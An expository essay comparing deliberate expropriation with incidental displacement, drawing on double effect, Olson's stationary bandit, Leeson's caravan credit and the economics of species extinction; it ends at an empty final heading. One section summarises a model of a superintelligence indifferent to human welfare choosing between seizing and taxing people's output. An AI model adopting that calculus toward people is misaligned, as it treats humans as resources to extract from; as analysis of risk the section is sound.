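# Incidental displacement and deliberate expropriation: how powerful agents treat weaker ones

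## Four ways a stronger party can harm a weaker one

A stronger party is an agent that can impose its choice on a weaker one, which cannot prevent it. Expropriation means deliberately taking a weaker party's goods, land or output because the taker wants them, as when an army carries off a village's harvest. Incidental displacement means destroying what a weaker party depends on as a by-product of a project that has nothing to do with that party. A company that drains a marsh to build an airport displaces the frogs living there, possibly without ever knowing about them.

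The difference matters because many protections for the weak, such as the profit from trading with them, give the stronger party a reason to want them around. It is harder to say whether such protections help a party that is merely in the way, or that nobody has noticed. There is a long record of how people treat wildlife. They have hunted animals, cleared the land they live on, killed them by accident and, in some places, set land aside for them. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence have used this record to argue about how a far more capable system would treat people.

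People harm elephants in four different ways, so a simple split in two is too coarse. Poachers kill elephants for their ivory. Farmers shoot elephants that raid their crops, but they want nothing from the animals and would be content if they walked away. A plantation company clears forest where elephants feed because it wants the land, and it would plant the same rows if no animals lived there. A mine upstream pollutes a river that elephants drink from, and its blasting frightens them off a feeding ground. The mining company has no use for that ground, and the harm is a side effect of work done elsewhere.

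Ivory poaching is deliberate expropriation, while plantations and mines displace elephants incidentally. Killing elephants to protect crops fits neither category well, because the harm is intended but the farmer takes nothing from them.

Animal welfare researchers have classified harms differently. Fraser and MacRae (2011), in *Four types of activities that affect animals*, distinguished keeping animals, harming them deliberately (hunting, slaughter, pest control), harming them directly but unintentionally (crop production, transport, lighting at night) and harming them indirectly by disturbing ecological systems. Their deliberate category includes both the ivory poacher and the farmer, and their indirect category includes both habitat destruction and pollution. This grouping suits their purpose of finding out what animal welfare science has neglected, but it is better to separate the poacher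 from the farmer when working out what would have stopped a given harm.

### A test, and where it blurs

One question sorts most cases: would the stronger party's plan change if the weaker party were not there?

| Case | What the stronger party is after | The plan if no elephants lived there |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory | Tusks | Collapses, because there is nothing to hunt |
| Crop raiding | A harvest | Keeps its aim and drops one step, the shooting |
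| Plantation | The ground under the forest | Stays the same |
| Pollution and noise | Ore from a mine elsewhere | Stays the same |

The answer to the previous question is the same for the plantation and the mine, but they differ in whether the project needs what the weaker party depends on. The plantation needs the land, while the mine can filter its water or blast at other hours and still sell its ore. A project can therefore often continue while reducing its spillover, but the forest survives only if the plantation goes somewhere else or does not go ahead.

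Seth Lazar, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of war, uses a test similar to this one. In a passage quoted in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Noncombatants* (Walen 2017), he writes that if he kills someone merely to remove a problem, he aims only at "ends that I could just as easily have realized had you been absent". Lazar's wording concerns only ends, so it doesn't distinguish the farmer from the plantation company. Both want a harvest, which they could get if there were no elephants. They differ in their plans, because only the farmer's plan includes a step that is about the elephant.

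The test gives a poor answer when someone seizes a thing the holder did not make. Suppose an army drives a people off a hillside to mine the ore beneath it. Without those people, the ore would still be there and the mine would be cheaper to open, so under the test the army resembles the plantation company. Yet the army knows who holds the hillside and deliberately takes it from them, which is expropriation in the ordinary sense. The answer would have been different if the army had come for grain, because there is no grain without farmers. The test separates things a holder produces from things a holder only occupies, which is a different distinction from the one between deliberate and incidental harm.

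Many holdings combine natural resources with someone's work. Farmland, for example, is soil that nobody made, plus the clearing and drainage that somebody did. Elephants push over trees and open up grassland, and a herder who moves cattle onto that grass profits from what the elephants have done. In *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, Tadros (2018) distinguishes using civilians in war from exploiting an opportunity that they create, and takes the main objection to be that they are used. The herder exploits an opportunity that the elephants created, but he does not use the elephants.

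The hillside is a case of expropriation because the people have a claim to it and the army decides to override that claim. The test leaves out both the claim and the decision. A planter would not ordinarily recognise any claim by elephants to the forest, which is a large part of why clearing it looks incidental. The most workable rule is to call a seizure of land expropriation when the taker sets out to dispossess a holder, and displacement when the holder is not part of the taker's plan.

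Foreseen harm is also hard to classify. A planter who clears a forest may know that the elephants living there will starve, so it would be odd to call their deaths an accident. But the deaths do nothing for the plan, because the planter would clear the same forest if it held no elephants.

### Double effect and Quinn's distinction

Philosophers have long argued over whether it matters morally if a death is intended or only foreseen. Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The doctrine is usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). Augustine had rejected private killing in self-defence, but Aquinas allowed it, provided that the defender intends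 to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

Joseph Mangan set out the doctrine in 1949 as four conditions that must all hold:

- the action is good in itself, or at least indifferent;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

In the standard example, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect condemn the terror bomber but may excuse the tactical one if the harm is in proportion to the military gain. Michael Walzer has argued that the agent must also accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to keep the harm small. A planter who used double effect to justify leaving a herd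 of elephants to starve would have to show that the crop was worth the harm to the elephants and that no less harmful site would do.

The doctrine's weak point is the notion of what a person intends. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses Jonathan Bennett's argument that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead until their government surrenders. His plan would still succeed if they escaped into deep shelters without the government finding out. On this narrow reading, he does not intend their deaths. An ivory poacher could likewise claim that he intends only to get the tusks and that the elephant's death is a side effect. If these arguments succeed, the doctrine condemns very little.

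Philippa Foot answered that some effects are so close to the intended one that they count as intended too. McMahan thinks this counts too many effects as intended. Followers of Aquinas want to be able to say that someone who turns a flame-thrower on an attacker may intend only to stop him, but death is about as close to being stopped in that way as it is to appearing dead.

Ordinary judgement does little to settle what people intend. Joshua Knobe, whose research is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Opponents of a plantation will therefore tend to describe the elephants' deaths as deliberate, and its supporters will tend not to. Both sides can at least check what the company would have done if the forest had been empty.

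In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) revised the doctrine to meet the difficulty. He defined direct agency as deliberately involving a victim in something because that involvement serves a purpose, where the victim is harmed by it, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. He called all other harmful agency indirect. Direct agency needs a stronger justification, he argued, because it carries an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. The poacher's plea about the elephant's death therefore fails, because he means to bring the elephant down and take its tusks. The planter means to do nothing to the elephant, so the planter's agency is indirect, and so is the mine's.

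Quinn also divided direct agency into two kinds, one illustrated by the poacher and the other by the farmer. *Nonresponsible Killers* (Journal of Moral Philosophy, 2018) quotes his contrast between agency that "benefits from the presence of the victim" and agency that "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". Philosophers now call the poacher's kind exploitative or opportunistic, and the farmer's kind eliminative. Quinn tentatively suggested that fatal exploitation is the harder of the two to justify. Lazar goes further in a passage that Walen quotes, supposing that one might permissibly kill one person eliminatively to save four lives besides one's own, but that killing opportunistically would require saving more, perhaps many more.

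Quinn's repair also has problems. McMahan imagines a nephew who asks his wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. The nephew deliberately involved his uncle in his purpose and harm followed, so the request seems to fit Quinn's definition of harmful direct agency, which is absurd. Quinn could reply that his principle applies only to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent intended. But then it also doesn't apply to a nephew who sends his uncle out hoping for lightning and an inheritance. The restriction also means that if elephants hold no rights against people, the principle adds nothing to the case against the ivory poacher, however exploitative the poaching is.

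### Whether the difference matters to the victim

Incidental harm can be as bad for the victim as deliberate harm. In *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, Bittel (2026) notes that a fish species goes extinct whether someone spears its last few members or fills in their pond with a bulldozer. He was writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US advocacy group, against a narrower official reading of "harm" in the Endangered Species Act. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, makes a related philosophical objection to a family of moral distinctions. Its main example is the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and the objection is that such distinctions are not important in the right way to the people who stand to suffer.

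Tadros argues that even if exploitative killing takes a stronger reason to justify than eliminative killing, it does not follow that exploitative killing is worse when neither is justified.

The objection is correct about what the victim loses. But the four kinds of harm are worth keeping apart because the people who cause them have different motives, and different things will change their minds. If buyers lose interest in ivory, poachers have less reason to hunt, but the farmer still has a field to defend and the plantation company still wants the land. A good fence satisfies the farmer but doesn't change the poacher's motive. The company will respond to the price of its crop, the cost of other land and the law on where it may plant. A charge on dirty water affects only the mine.

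Fraser and MacRae argue that to prevent unintended and indirect harms, people have to understand the damage, find the motivation to avoid it and look for less harmful ways of getting what they want. Knowledge matters less in preventing deliberate harms such as poaching, because a poacher already knows he is harming the elephant.

Motives can also be mixed. A farmer may shoot a raiding elephant and then sell its tusks. Walen argues that mixed motives do little to make an act impermissible. A person who acts partly from hatred, but who would do only what is permissible anyway, still acts permissibly. Mixed motives matter much more for predicting behaviour. Even if a fence protects the maize, the farmer may still kill the elephant if its tusks are worth more than the crop.

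### Four terms from economics

Four terms help explain how prices and bargains can restrain a stronger party. A property right is an enforceable claim to use a thing, exclude others from it and, usually, sell it. Gains from trade are the benefits both sides get from an exchange, compared with not trading. A transaction cost is the cost of finding, agreeing and enforcing a deal. An externality is an uncompensated cost to someone who is not party to the decision.

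Suppose a village lives off a forest worth 100 to it, and a plantation company could make 150 from the same land. If the villagers have a property right in the forest, the company has to buy it. At a price of 120, the village gains 20 and the company gains 30, so the gains from trade are 50. If surveys, lawyers and haggling would cost more than 50, no deal is worth making. If the villagers have no property right, the company can clear the forest without paying, and their loss of 100 is an externality.

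Now suppose the forest is worth 200 to the village. If the villagers have a property right, they refuse to sell, because the company cannot profitably offer them enough. The company clears the land as before if they have no such right, because it gains 150 and the village bears the loss of 200.

Elephants are like the villagers without a property right, and they could not bargain even if the law gave them one. A state or a charity can hold land and negotiate for them, but it will pay only what the elephants are worth to it. Economists usually count costs to people, so they count the herd's own loss only as far as some person cares about it.

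## When a stronger party trades or taxes instead of seizing everything

A plantation company can take all of a village's forest if the village has no enforceable right to it, because the company wants only the land. Villagers have more protection from an armed band that wants their harvest, since there will be no harvest next year unless the villagers plant one. Economists have used this dependence to explain why a party strong enough to take everything often takes less.

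### Bandits who settle down

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a bandit who holds a territory gets more in the long run by taking a share of what people produce than by seizing everything. A roving bandit has no reason to leave a village anything, because he will soon be gone. Villagers who expect to lose whatever they make produce very little, which leaves little to steal. A stationary bandit keeps other thieves out and collects from the same people every year, and because they keep the rest, they go on working. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the robbers who came and went.

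Olson called this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest. If a ruler collects a third of any rise in his subjects' income, he will spend on public order and other public goods until the last dollar he spends raises their income by only three dollars, because he gets one of the three back. He will also raise taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he collected less. Even at that tax rate, his subjects are better off than they would be among roving bandits.

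McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a ruling democratic majority that earns market income takes less from everyone else than an autocrat would, because high taxes also reduce the majority's earnings. If its share of market income is large enough, it redistributes nothing to itself.

Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk. But a rancher looks after cattle because he makes money from them, which gives him no reason to look after the elk on the same land. Olson also thought that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer or enslave one another, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile.

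The restraint also depends on how far ahead the ruler looks. One who cares only about the coming year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. One who doesn't care about future output at all behaves like a roving bandit. A ruler can promise not to confiscate anything, but no court in his territory can hold him to it. Olson thought subjects therefore had good reason to be sincere when they wished their king a long life.

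Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises a different objection, that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, while Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits who weren't. Olson did allow for rulers who want military power and prestige, and he counted these among the things they spend revenue on. This explains why such rulers tax heavily, but not why a ruler would wreck his own tax base for something he cares about more.

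### Producing little until someone pays

Olson's bandit has to stay in one place, but Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studied armed traders who kept moving. In west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans of typically 70 or 80 people collected ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villages far inland and took them to European exporters on the coast. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and could fetch reinforcements or leave with their loot before anyone caught them. The villagers could not move away, and refusing to deal with a caravan that had robbed them would not stop it from robbing them again.

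In Leeson's model, villagers choose how much to produce. If they build up a large stock of goods, a caravan has reason to plunder it, because it gains more by stealing the goods than by buying them. If they produce barely enough to live on, the village is not worth the journey, so the caravan stays at home. The village is then safe but poor, and both sides lose the gains from trade.

Trading on credit left the caravan little to steal. It handed over cloth, alcohol or tobacco in advance, and the villagers gathered the ivory or rubber afterwards. The caravan could not steal rubber that nobody had collected, and by the time it returned, the villagers had usually consumed the goods it had advanced.

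A caravan will accept these terms only if it is patient enough. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, which is the value today of one unit received a period later. A caravan that gains 50 from goods delivered later and 30 from staying at home will pay in advance if its discount factor is above 30/50, or 0.6. Once it has paid, it needs its debtors alive and working, which gives it a reason to protect them from other caravans.

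Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers. Credit agreements rarely appear in records from the first half of the nineteenth century and are common in the second half. Leeson connects the change to the decline of the slave trade, which Angola prohibited in 1836, and the growing importance of ivory, rubber and wax. A village could leave rubber in the forest until a buyer had paid, which it could not do with people or cattle.

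Villages that held much of their wealth in slaves and livestock remained exposed to raids by impatient caravans. These villages demanded tribute from patient caravans, which Leeson interprets as a premium to cover losses from the raids. The pattern fits his theory, although the end of legal slave exports changed many things besides what villages could keep out of the caravans' reach.

The elephants had no such defence, because they grow tusks whether or not anyone pays for them. The advance payment went to the hunter.

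### Thompson's model of superintelligence

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies these ideas to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Thompson imagines a system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. He then makes the humans' position worse one step at a time.

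At first, people can still punish the system through their government. The system would gain most by stealing zinc and getting away with it, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished. It therefore buys zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing. If punishing the system would hurt people more than tolerating the theft, they won't do it, and the threat of punishment won't deter the system.

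Next, Thompson supposes that the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. The system then has to choose between taking everything once, with poor years afterward, and taking a smaller amount every year, which Thompson calls skimming. Being able to move protects people only if a rival takes less. Thompson suggests that a rival might do so because it needs little zinc or is more benevolent.

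In the third case people have nowhere to go, either because one system dominates or because several collude. The system now has an encompassing interest like that of Olson's ruler, and it chooses between seizing everything and taxing. It taxes if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where

- S is what the stronger party gets in the first period if it seizes everything;
- T is what it gets in every period if it taxes;
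- s is what it gets in each later period if it has already seized everything;
- δ is its discount factor, between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side is the immediate gain from seizing rather than taxing. Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, or T/(1 − δ). Seizing yields S now and s in every later period, which is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Thompson's condition comes from requiring the first total to be at least as large as the second and multiplying both by 1 − δ.

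Suppose seizing everything yields S = 100 in the first period and s = 10 in each later period, while taxing yields T = 40 every period. Seizing then brings in 60 more than taxing in the first period and 30 less in each later one. Taxing is at least as good once the discount factor δ reaches 60/90, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 in total and seizing 110. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190.

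Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and backup copies can preserve it. He also warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term, as some safety researchers have proposed, could make a powerful system more predatory. But a system that could last a very long time might still expect to lose its position soon. Olson's insecure rulers confiscated property because they expected to lose power, and a superintelligence that expected a rival to displace it would have the same motive.

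People may still live badly when a stronger party doesn't seize everything. Thompson accepts that his model covers slavery, in which the system would give people food, healthcare and education as far as this increased what it could extract from them.

In Thompson's last case, the system has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no stake in later output. He uses Leeson's credit game, in which people produce only what they need until the system pays them in advance. The system pays if it is patient enough to prefer trading with people to ignoring them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor leave, and the system is impatient. His argument is mainly about a system that wants what people have, although he suggests that people might bribe an indifferent one to limit its side effects.

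### When the taker can do without the holder

Thompson assumes that S > T > s. The second inequality means that people who have lost everything produce so little afterwards that the system would have collected more by taxing them. Dropping that inequality leads to a result that is not in his paper.

If what the stronger party seizes keeps yielding just as much without its holder, s is at least equal to T. Seizing then brings in more than taxing in the first period and at least as much in every later one, so it is the better choice at any discount factor below 1. In the formula, S − s is no larger than S − T, so multiplying S − s by a discount factor below 1 gives less than S − T.

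The table keeps S at 100 and T at 40 and changes only s. These figures are not Thompson's either.

| Yield per period after seizure (s) | Lowest discount factor at which taxing is at least as good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | None below 1 |

The stronger party's patience therefore helps the weaker party only if the stronger party needs the weaker one for future output. When an army drives a people off a hillside, s is close to zero if the army came for their grain, but can be as high as T if it came for the ore.

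Thompson's zinc example is awkward because people mine zinc rather than create it. Refusing to mine it protects them only as long as a superintelligence relies on them to do so. Ivory and rubber also existed before any caravan paid for them, but the caravans depended on villagers to collect them. Thompson expects comparative advantage to make a superintelligence rely on people in a similar way, since its own effort would be worth more in other work.

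He also applies the model to pollution, and argues that a sufficiently patient system would keep its pollution to a sustainable level. The argument holds if the pollution reduces what the system can collect later. But if the pollution harms only those from whom the system collects nothing, S, T and s all stay the same. For example, a plantation company that starves a herd of elephants loses no future income from them, because it wasn't collecting any.

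### Treaties and battles in North America

Land can stay productive after its holders leave, so a stronger party that wants land needs some other reason for restraint. One possible reason is that fighting is expensive. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, used this to explain relations between Native Americans and white settlers. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, their model holds that both groups chose between fighting over land and negotiating for it based on the relative costs. Better weapons for one side made fighting more likely, and clearer land rights made negotiation more likely.

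Treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, according to a summary by the journalist John Tierney quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. After the army expanded during the Civil War, the number of battles soared and treaties ceased. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the earlier, more peaceful period at about 1830.

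Anderson and McChesney held the standing army responsible for much of the shift from negotiating for land to seizing it. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to settle peacefully. Once there was a permanent federal army, they could lobby Washington to take the land for them while other people bore most of the cost. Full-time officers and military bureaucrats also had their own interest in fighting. In a 1995 book quoted in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (2017), Anderson wrote that their "career and budgets were advanced by fighting wars".

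Property rights changed as the frontier moved west. Many eastern tribes farmed land that other tribes recognised as theirs, so a buyer knew whom to deal with. Plains tribes followed the bison and found it harder to enforce claims to particular places, which made sales harder to arrange. The frontier reached the Plains at roughly the time the army was growing, so counting treaties and battles by decade cannot show how much each change contributed.

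A land treaty may not be a voluntary sale. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, examined treaty terms and concluded that the US government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for Native American land.

Suppose land is worth 100 to its residents and 150 to settlers, who are certain to win a war. If the war would cost the settlers 130, they will pay up to 130 to avoid it. If it would cost them 40, they will pay at most 40. The residents may still sign, because they expect to lose the land anyway and 40 is better than nothing. Both agreements count as treaties, but the second leaves the residents 60 worse off than if they had kept the land.

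*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models this kind of pressure. The settlers choose how much violence to use before any negotiation, and the Indigenous people choose how strongly to resist. The settlers then offer a payment, and a refusal leads to war. Violence here includes threats, as well as settlement that drives away game and spreads disease.

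In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's theoretical model, which they illustrate with historical examples, settlers use violence early so that they can pay less later. When activists make resistance easier, the settlers use less violence and pay more. A peaceful exchange is also more likely when the Indigenous people depend more on the settlers' economy, because the payment is then worth more to them.

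They also point out that the tribes had essentially one buyer. The Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* prevented private settlers from making competing offers, and the United States claimed a right of first purchase that shut out the European powers. A tribe that disliked the government's price could not sell its land to another buyer, unlike the people in Thompson's second case, who can do so with their zinc production.

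## How land conversion destroys species that nobody wants to harm

Tribes that could sell to only one buyer got a poor price for their land, but wild animals are paid nothing for theirs. Whether they keep it depends on what its owner can earn with and without them. Economists have described two ways an owner's pursuit of profit can wipe out a species. One is harvest, a form of expropriation in which the owner kills every animal because he would rather have the money than a breeding herd. The other is conversion, a form of incidental displacement in which he clears the land for a more profitable use and the animals die as a result.

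### When killing the last whale pays

Fisheries economists used to blame overfishing on open access. If anyone may fish, a fish left in the sea goes to another boat, so nobody has a reason to spare it. Crutchfield and Zellner concluded in 1962 that a private owner would never reduce a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. But in two 1973 articles, the mathematician Colin Clark showed that an owner with complete control of a stock could still make the most money by destroying it.

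Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, give his two conditions:

- the owner's discount rate is higher than the fastest rate at which the population can grow;
- the last animals can still be caught at a profit.

The discount rate is the yearly return an owner requires for waiting, which is usually what his money could earn elsewhere. A rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

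Suppose someone owns a herd of 1,000 whales that grows by at most 4 per cent a year, and he makes $10,000 on each whale he catches, however few are left. If he takes only the yearly increase, he catches at most 40 whales a year and earns $400,000. If he kills them all, he makes $10 million, which earns $1 million a year when invested at 10 per cent. Letting the herd grow first doesn't help, because its value rises by at most 4 per cent a year while the invested money grows by 10 per cent.

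The standard growth model gives the same result. If g is the maximum growth rate, x the number of animals and K the number the habitat can support, the population grows by gx(1 − x/K) a year. One more animal adds g(1 − 2x/K) to yearly growth. If catching costs don't depend on x, the owner reduces the stock until this figure equals his discount rate, i. With g at 4 per cent and i at 3 per cent, he stops at K/8, well below the K/2 that gives the largest sustainable catch. If i is above g, no stock is small enough to satisfy the equation, and he kills them all.

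Clark also gave a stricter version of the condition, in which the discount rate must be more than twice the growth rate. This version accounts for a second reason to wait, which is that a larger herd may be cheaper to hunt. The whale owner meets it too, since 10 per cent is more than twice 4 per cent.

He faces much the same choice between seizing and taxing as the superintelligence in Thompson's model. A slow-breeding animal is like a population that can pay very little tax.

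The second condition often fails. Sinn (1982) showed in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* that if the cost of catching animals rises without limit as they become scarce, hunting becomes unprofitable while some are still alive. Such a rise is plausible for fish scattered across an ocean, but less so for the Peruvian anchovy, which gathers in schools that boats can catch efficiently until very few fish are left.

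The high cost of hunting may not save a species that needs a minimum number of animals to breed. If hunting is still profitable below that number, the survivors will die out even if hunters then stop. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that an owner whose stock is just above the minimum may do best by harvesting it to extinction, even at a low discount rate, because recovery would take so long. In her model, a large starting stock can survive even at a high discount rate.

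Researchers disagree about how often real owners would behave like Clark's. Grafton and colleagues claimed in 2007 that the most profitable stocks in actual fisheries are larger than those that give the biggest sustainable catch, and that extinction is not a danger even at high discount rates. Clark and his colleagues disputed this, and in 2015 Munro and Sumaila described the argument as still going on. In the early Dutch whaling industry, an owner would probably have done less damage than the hunters did. Allen and Keay, in *Saving the Whales*, found that rules designed only to maximise the industry's profits could have saved the eastern Arctic bowhead whale and raised the whalers' incomes.

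### When the land is worth more than the animals

Clark's theory explains the loss of animals that people want to catch, but not why a beetle with no market value disappears when a forest becomes a cattle ranch. Fisher's *Aspects of Species Extinction* (1987) therefore modelled habitat loss separately from overharvesting, and noted that most informed people thought habitat loss was more important.

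The economist Timothy Swanson traced the gap to the theory's origins in fishing. Few people want the sea for anything that would exclude fish, so fisheries models could treat habitat as fixed and free. On land, people decide how much habitat a species gets. In *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (1994), Swanson argued that overhunting and habitat loss both ultimately happen because people move their investment from wild species to assets that pay better.

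His thesis, *The International Regulation of Extinction*, sets out the condition under which a species keeps its land. In simplified notation, an owner who wants the highest return leaves a further hectare to the species only if

v × h ≥ i × P

where

- v is the profit he gets from one more animal;
- h is the number of animals that the extra hectare adds each year;
- P is the price of the hectare;
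- i is the yearly return on other investments.

If a hectare costs $1,000 and other investments return 5 per cent, the animals on it have to bring in at least $50 a year to justify keeping it as habitat. A beetle that nobody buys brings in nothing, so it fails this condition wherever the land has a price. The rancher would make the same plan if the beetle had never lived there. Swanson describes such species as undercut rather than overexploited.

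Put more simply, decision-makers convert land when its new use pays them more than its present use. The following figures are invented, and the profits for pasture and crops are net of clearing costs.

| Use of one hectare | Yearly profit to the landholder | Yearly benefit to other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | $20 | $130 | $150 |
| Pasture | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Crops | $100 | $0 | $100 |

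A landholder clears a forest to plant crops. He gains $80 a year and other people lose $130, a net loss of $50. If the slope is too steep for crops, he clears the forest for pasture instead. If there is no road and either use would earn him only $10, he leaves the trees standing, although he cares no more about the forest than before. A new road could then make crops profitable and lead him to clear it.

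The value of the timber can add to the pressure to clear land. If a landowner could sell the trees for $1,000 and invest the money at 5 per cent, clearing would bring him another $50 a year. Swanson counts this income as part of the cost of keeping land wild. Tropical hardwoods are valuable but grow slowly, so they meet Clark's conditions for harvest, and they also stand on land that someone may want for cattle.

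### Benefits the landholder cannot collect

The $130 in the table is an externality, so the landholder would make the same choice if it were $13,000. He would keep the forest only if he could collect at least $80 of the $130 from visitors, a government or outsiders willing to pay for habitat.

Some benefits of wild species are particularly hard to charge for. Swanson's main examples are information and insurance. A forest plant may show chemists how to make a drug, but once they know how, they don't need to keep buying the plant. Wild relatives of crops protect farmers everywhere against diseases that could destroy a uniform harvest, yet the country where these wild plants grow cannot bill those farmers. Governments can therefore face the same problem as a single landholder, because a country that preserves its forest bears the cost while most of the benefit goes abroad.

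Fisher showed that decision-makers can also undervalue habitat by ignoring what they might learn later. Suppose clearing a forest earns 10 in this decade and 10 in the next. If the forest is kept, there is a one-in-five chance that a plant in it will turn out to be worth 80 in the next decade, and otherwise it earns nothing. A planner who compares the average earnings gets 16 for keeping the forest and 20 for clearing it, so she clears it.

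But if she will know the plant's value before the next decade begins, she can wait and clear the forest only if the plant is worthless. Waiting then earns 80 one time in five and 10 the other four times, for an average of 24. Waiting has this advantage because she can clear the forest later but can't restore it once it is cleared. Fisher assumed a public decision-maker who counts benefits to everyone, whereas a private landholder who would receive none of the 80 has no reason to wait.

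### Where wildlife earns money

If Swanson is right, animals should do better where whoever controls the land can profit from them. African elephants are a useful case because they are valuable but expensive to keep. According to Swanson, each one needs about 50 hectares of grazing. If cattle would earn $4 a hectare each year on that land, an elephant has to bring in $200 a year, plus the value of any crops it eats, to be worth keeping.

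Ivory could in principle have covered such costs. In the 1980s it sold for more than $140 a kilogram in Japan, while poachers received only $5 to $10. But most of the difference did not go to the people or governments whose land the elephants lived on. Swanson argued that governments earned little from elephants and so spent little on managing them, which left the herds open to poachers.

His table of elephant counts shows how much countries differed:

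| Country | Elephants in 1979 | Elephants in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 316,300 | 61,000 |
| Zambia | 150,000 | 32,000 |
| Sudan | 134,000 | 22,000 |
| Central African Republic | 63,000 | 23,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 30,000 | 52,000 |
| Botswana | 20,000 | 68,000 |
| Namibia | 2,700 | 5,700 |

The first four countries spent an average of about $15 per square kilometre on parks and protection, among the lowest in Africa. This fits Swanson's argument, but the counts are not good enough to test it properly. He puts the fastest possible growth of an elephant population at 6 per cent a year, which would increase a herd by about 79 per cent in ten years. Botswana's count more than tripled and Namibia's more than doubled, so some of the increase must come from migration or better counting. Low spending on parks is also different from low income for landholders, and poor governments may have spent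 little on everything.

Some later schemes pay people on the land more directly. Since 1996, Namibia has allowed rural communities to form conservancies and keep income from tourism and hunting. In the Andes, communities shear wild vicuñas, small relatives of the llama, and sell the wool without killing the animals. Both arrangements raise v for the people who decide how to use the land. Namibia's elephant count was already rising before the conservancies existed, so an increase after 1996 would not by itself show that the conservancies worked.

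Income from wild animals may also be too small to make people want more of them. *The Economic Implications of A Multiple Species Approach to Bioeconomic Modelling* (Fleming and Alexander, 2002) describes Bulte and van Kooten's model of Kenya's elephants, which counts income from hunting and tourism and subtracts damage to crops and habitat. The most profitable herd was 15,700 elephants, about 300 fewer than Kenya had at the time. On these figures, profit would have justified keeping nearly all the existing elephants but not rebuilding the much larger herds of earlier decades.

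### Species that nobody will pay for

Paying landholders for wildlife can also protect species that earn nothing, if they share land with species that earn enough. In Fleming and Alexander's model, the earnings of all the species on a piece of land count together. Suppose cattle would earn $10 a hectare, while elephants earn $6 and rhinos $7. Neither elephants nor rhinos alone would justify keeping the land wild, but together they earn $13. Frogs and beetles on that land also keep their habitat, although they earn nothing.

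This protection extends only to species that don't reduce the landholder's income. Fleming and Alexander also consider African wild dogs, which eat impala. A landholder who sells impala may earn more by getting rid of the dogs, just as Olson's rancher protects his cattle from wolves. The frogs are also safe only as long as the landholder can't profit from draining their pond.

Higher prices for wildlife can also do harm. In Swanson's theory, a higher ivory price helps elephants if the money goes to whoever controls the land, because it makes keeping them more worthwhile. If nobody controls hunting, the higher price attracts more poachers. He therefore thought that banning trade in wildlife products, as governments did with ivory from 1990, could reduce poaching but make elephants more likely to lose their land. Bulte and van Kooten's results were more favourable to the ban. In their model,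 Kenya has more elephants under the ban than under controlled hunting if the discount rate is above 3.5 per cent. Fleming and Alexander consider a rate above that level highly likely in a developing country.

Even a scheme that works can stop working when prices change. Fleming and Alexander cite a model by Skonhoft in which higher profits from farming or other uses of the land lead to a lasting loss of habitat and animals, whether or not people hunt them. On the land where elephants and rhinos together earn $13 a hectare, a rise in beef prices that increased the profit from cattle to $14 would lead the owner to convert it. The owner would also convert it if cattle still earned $10 but a drop in tourism reduced the income from wildlife to $9.

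## How much wildlife loss is deliberate, and which kind has been easier to stop

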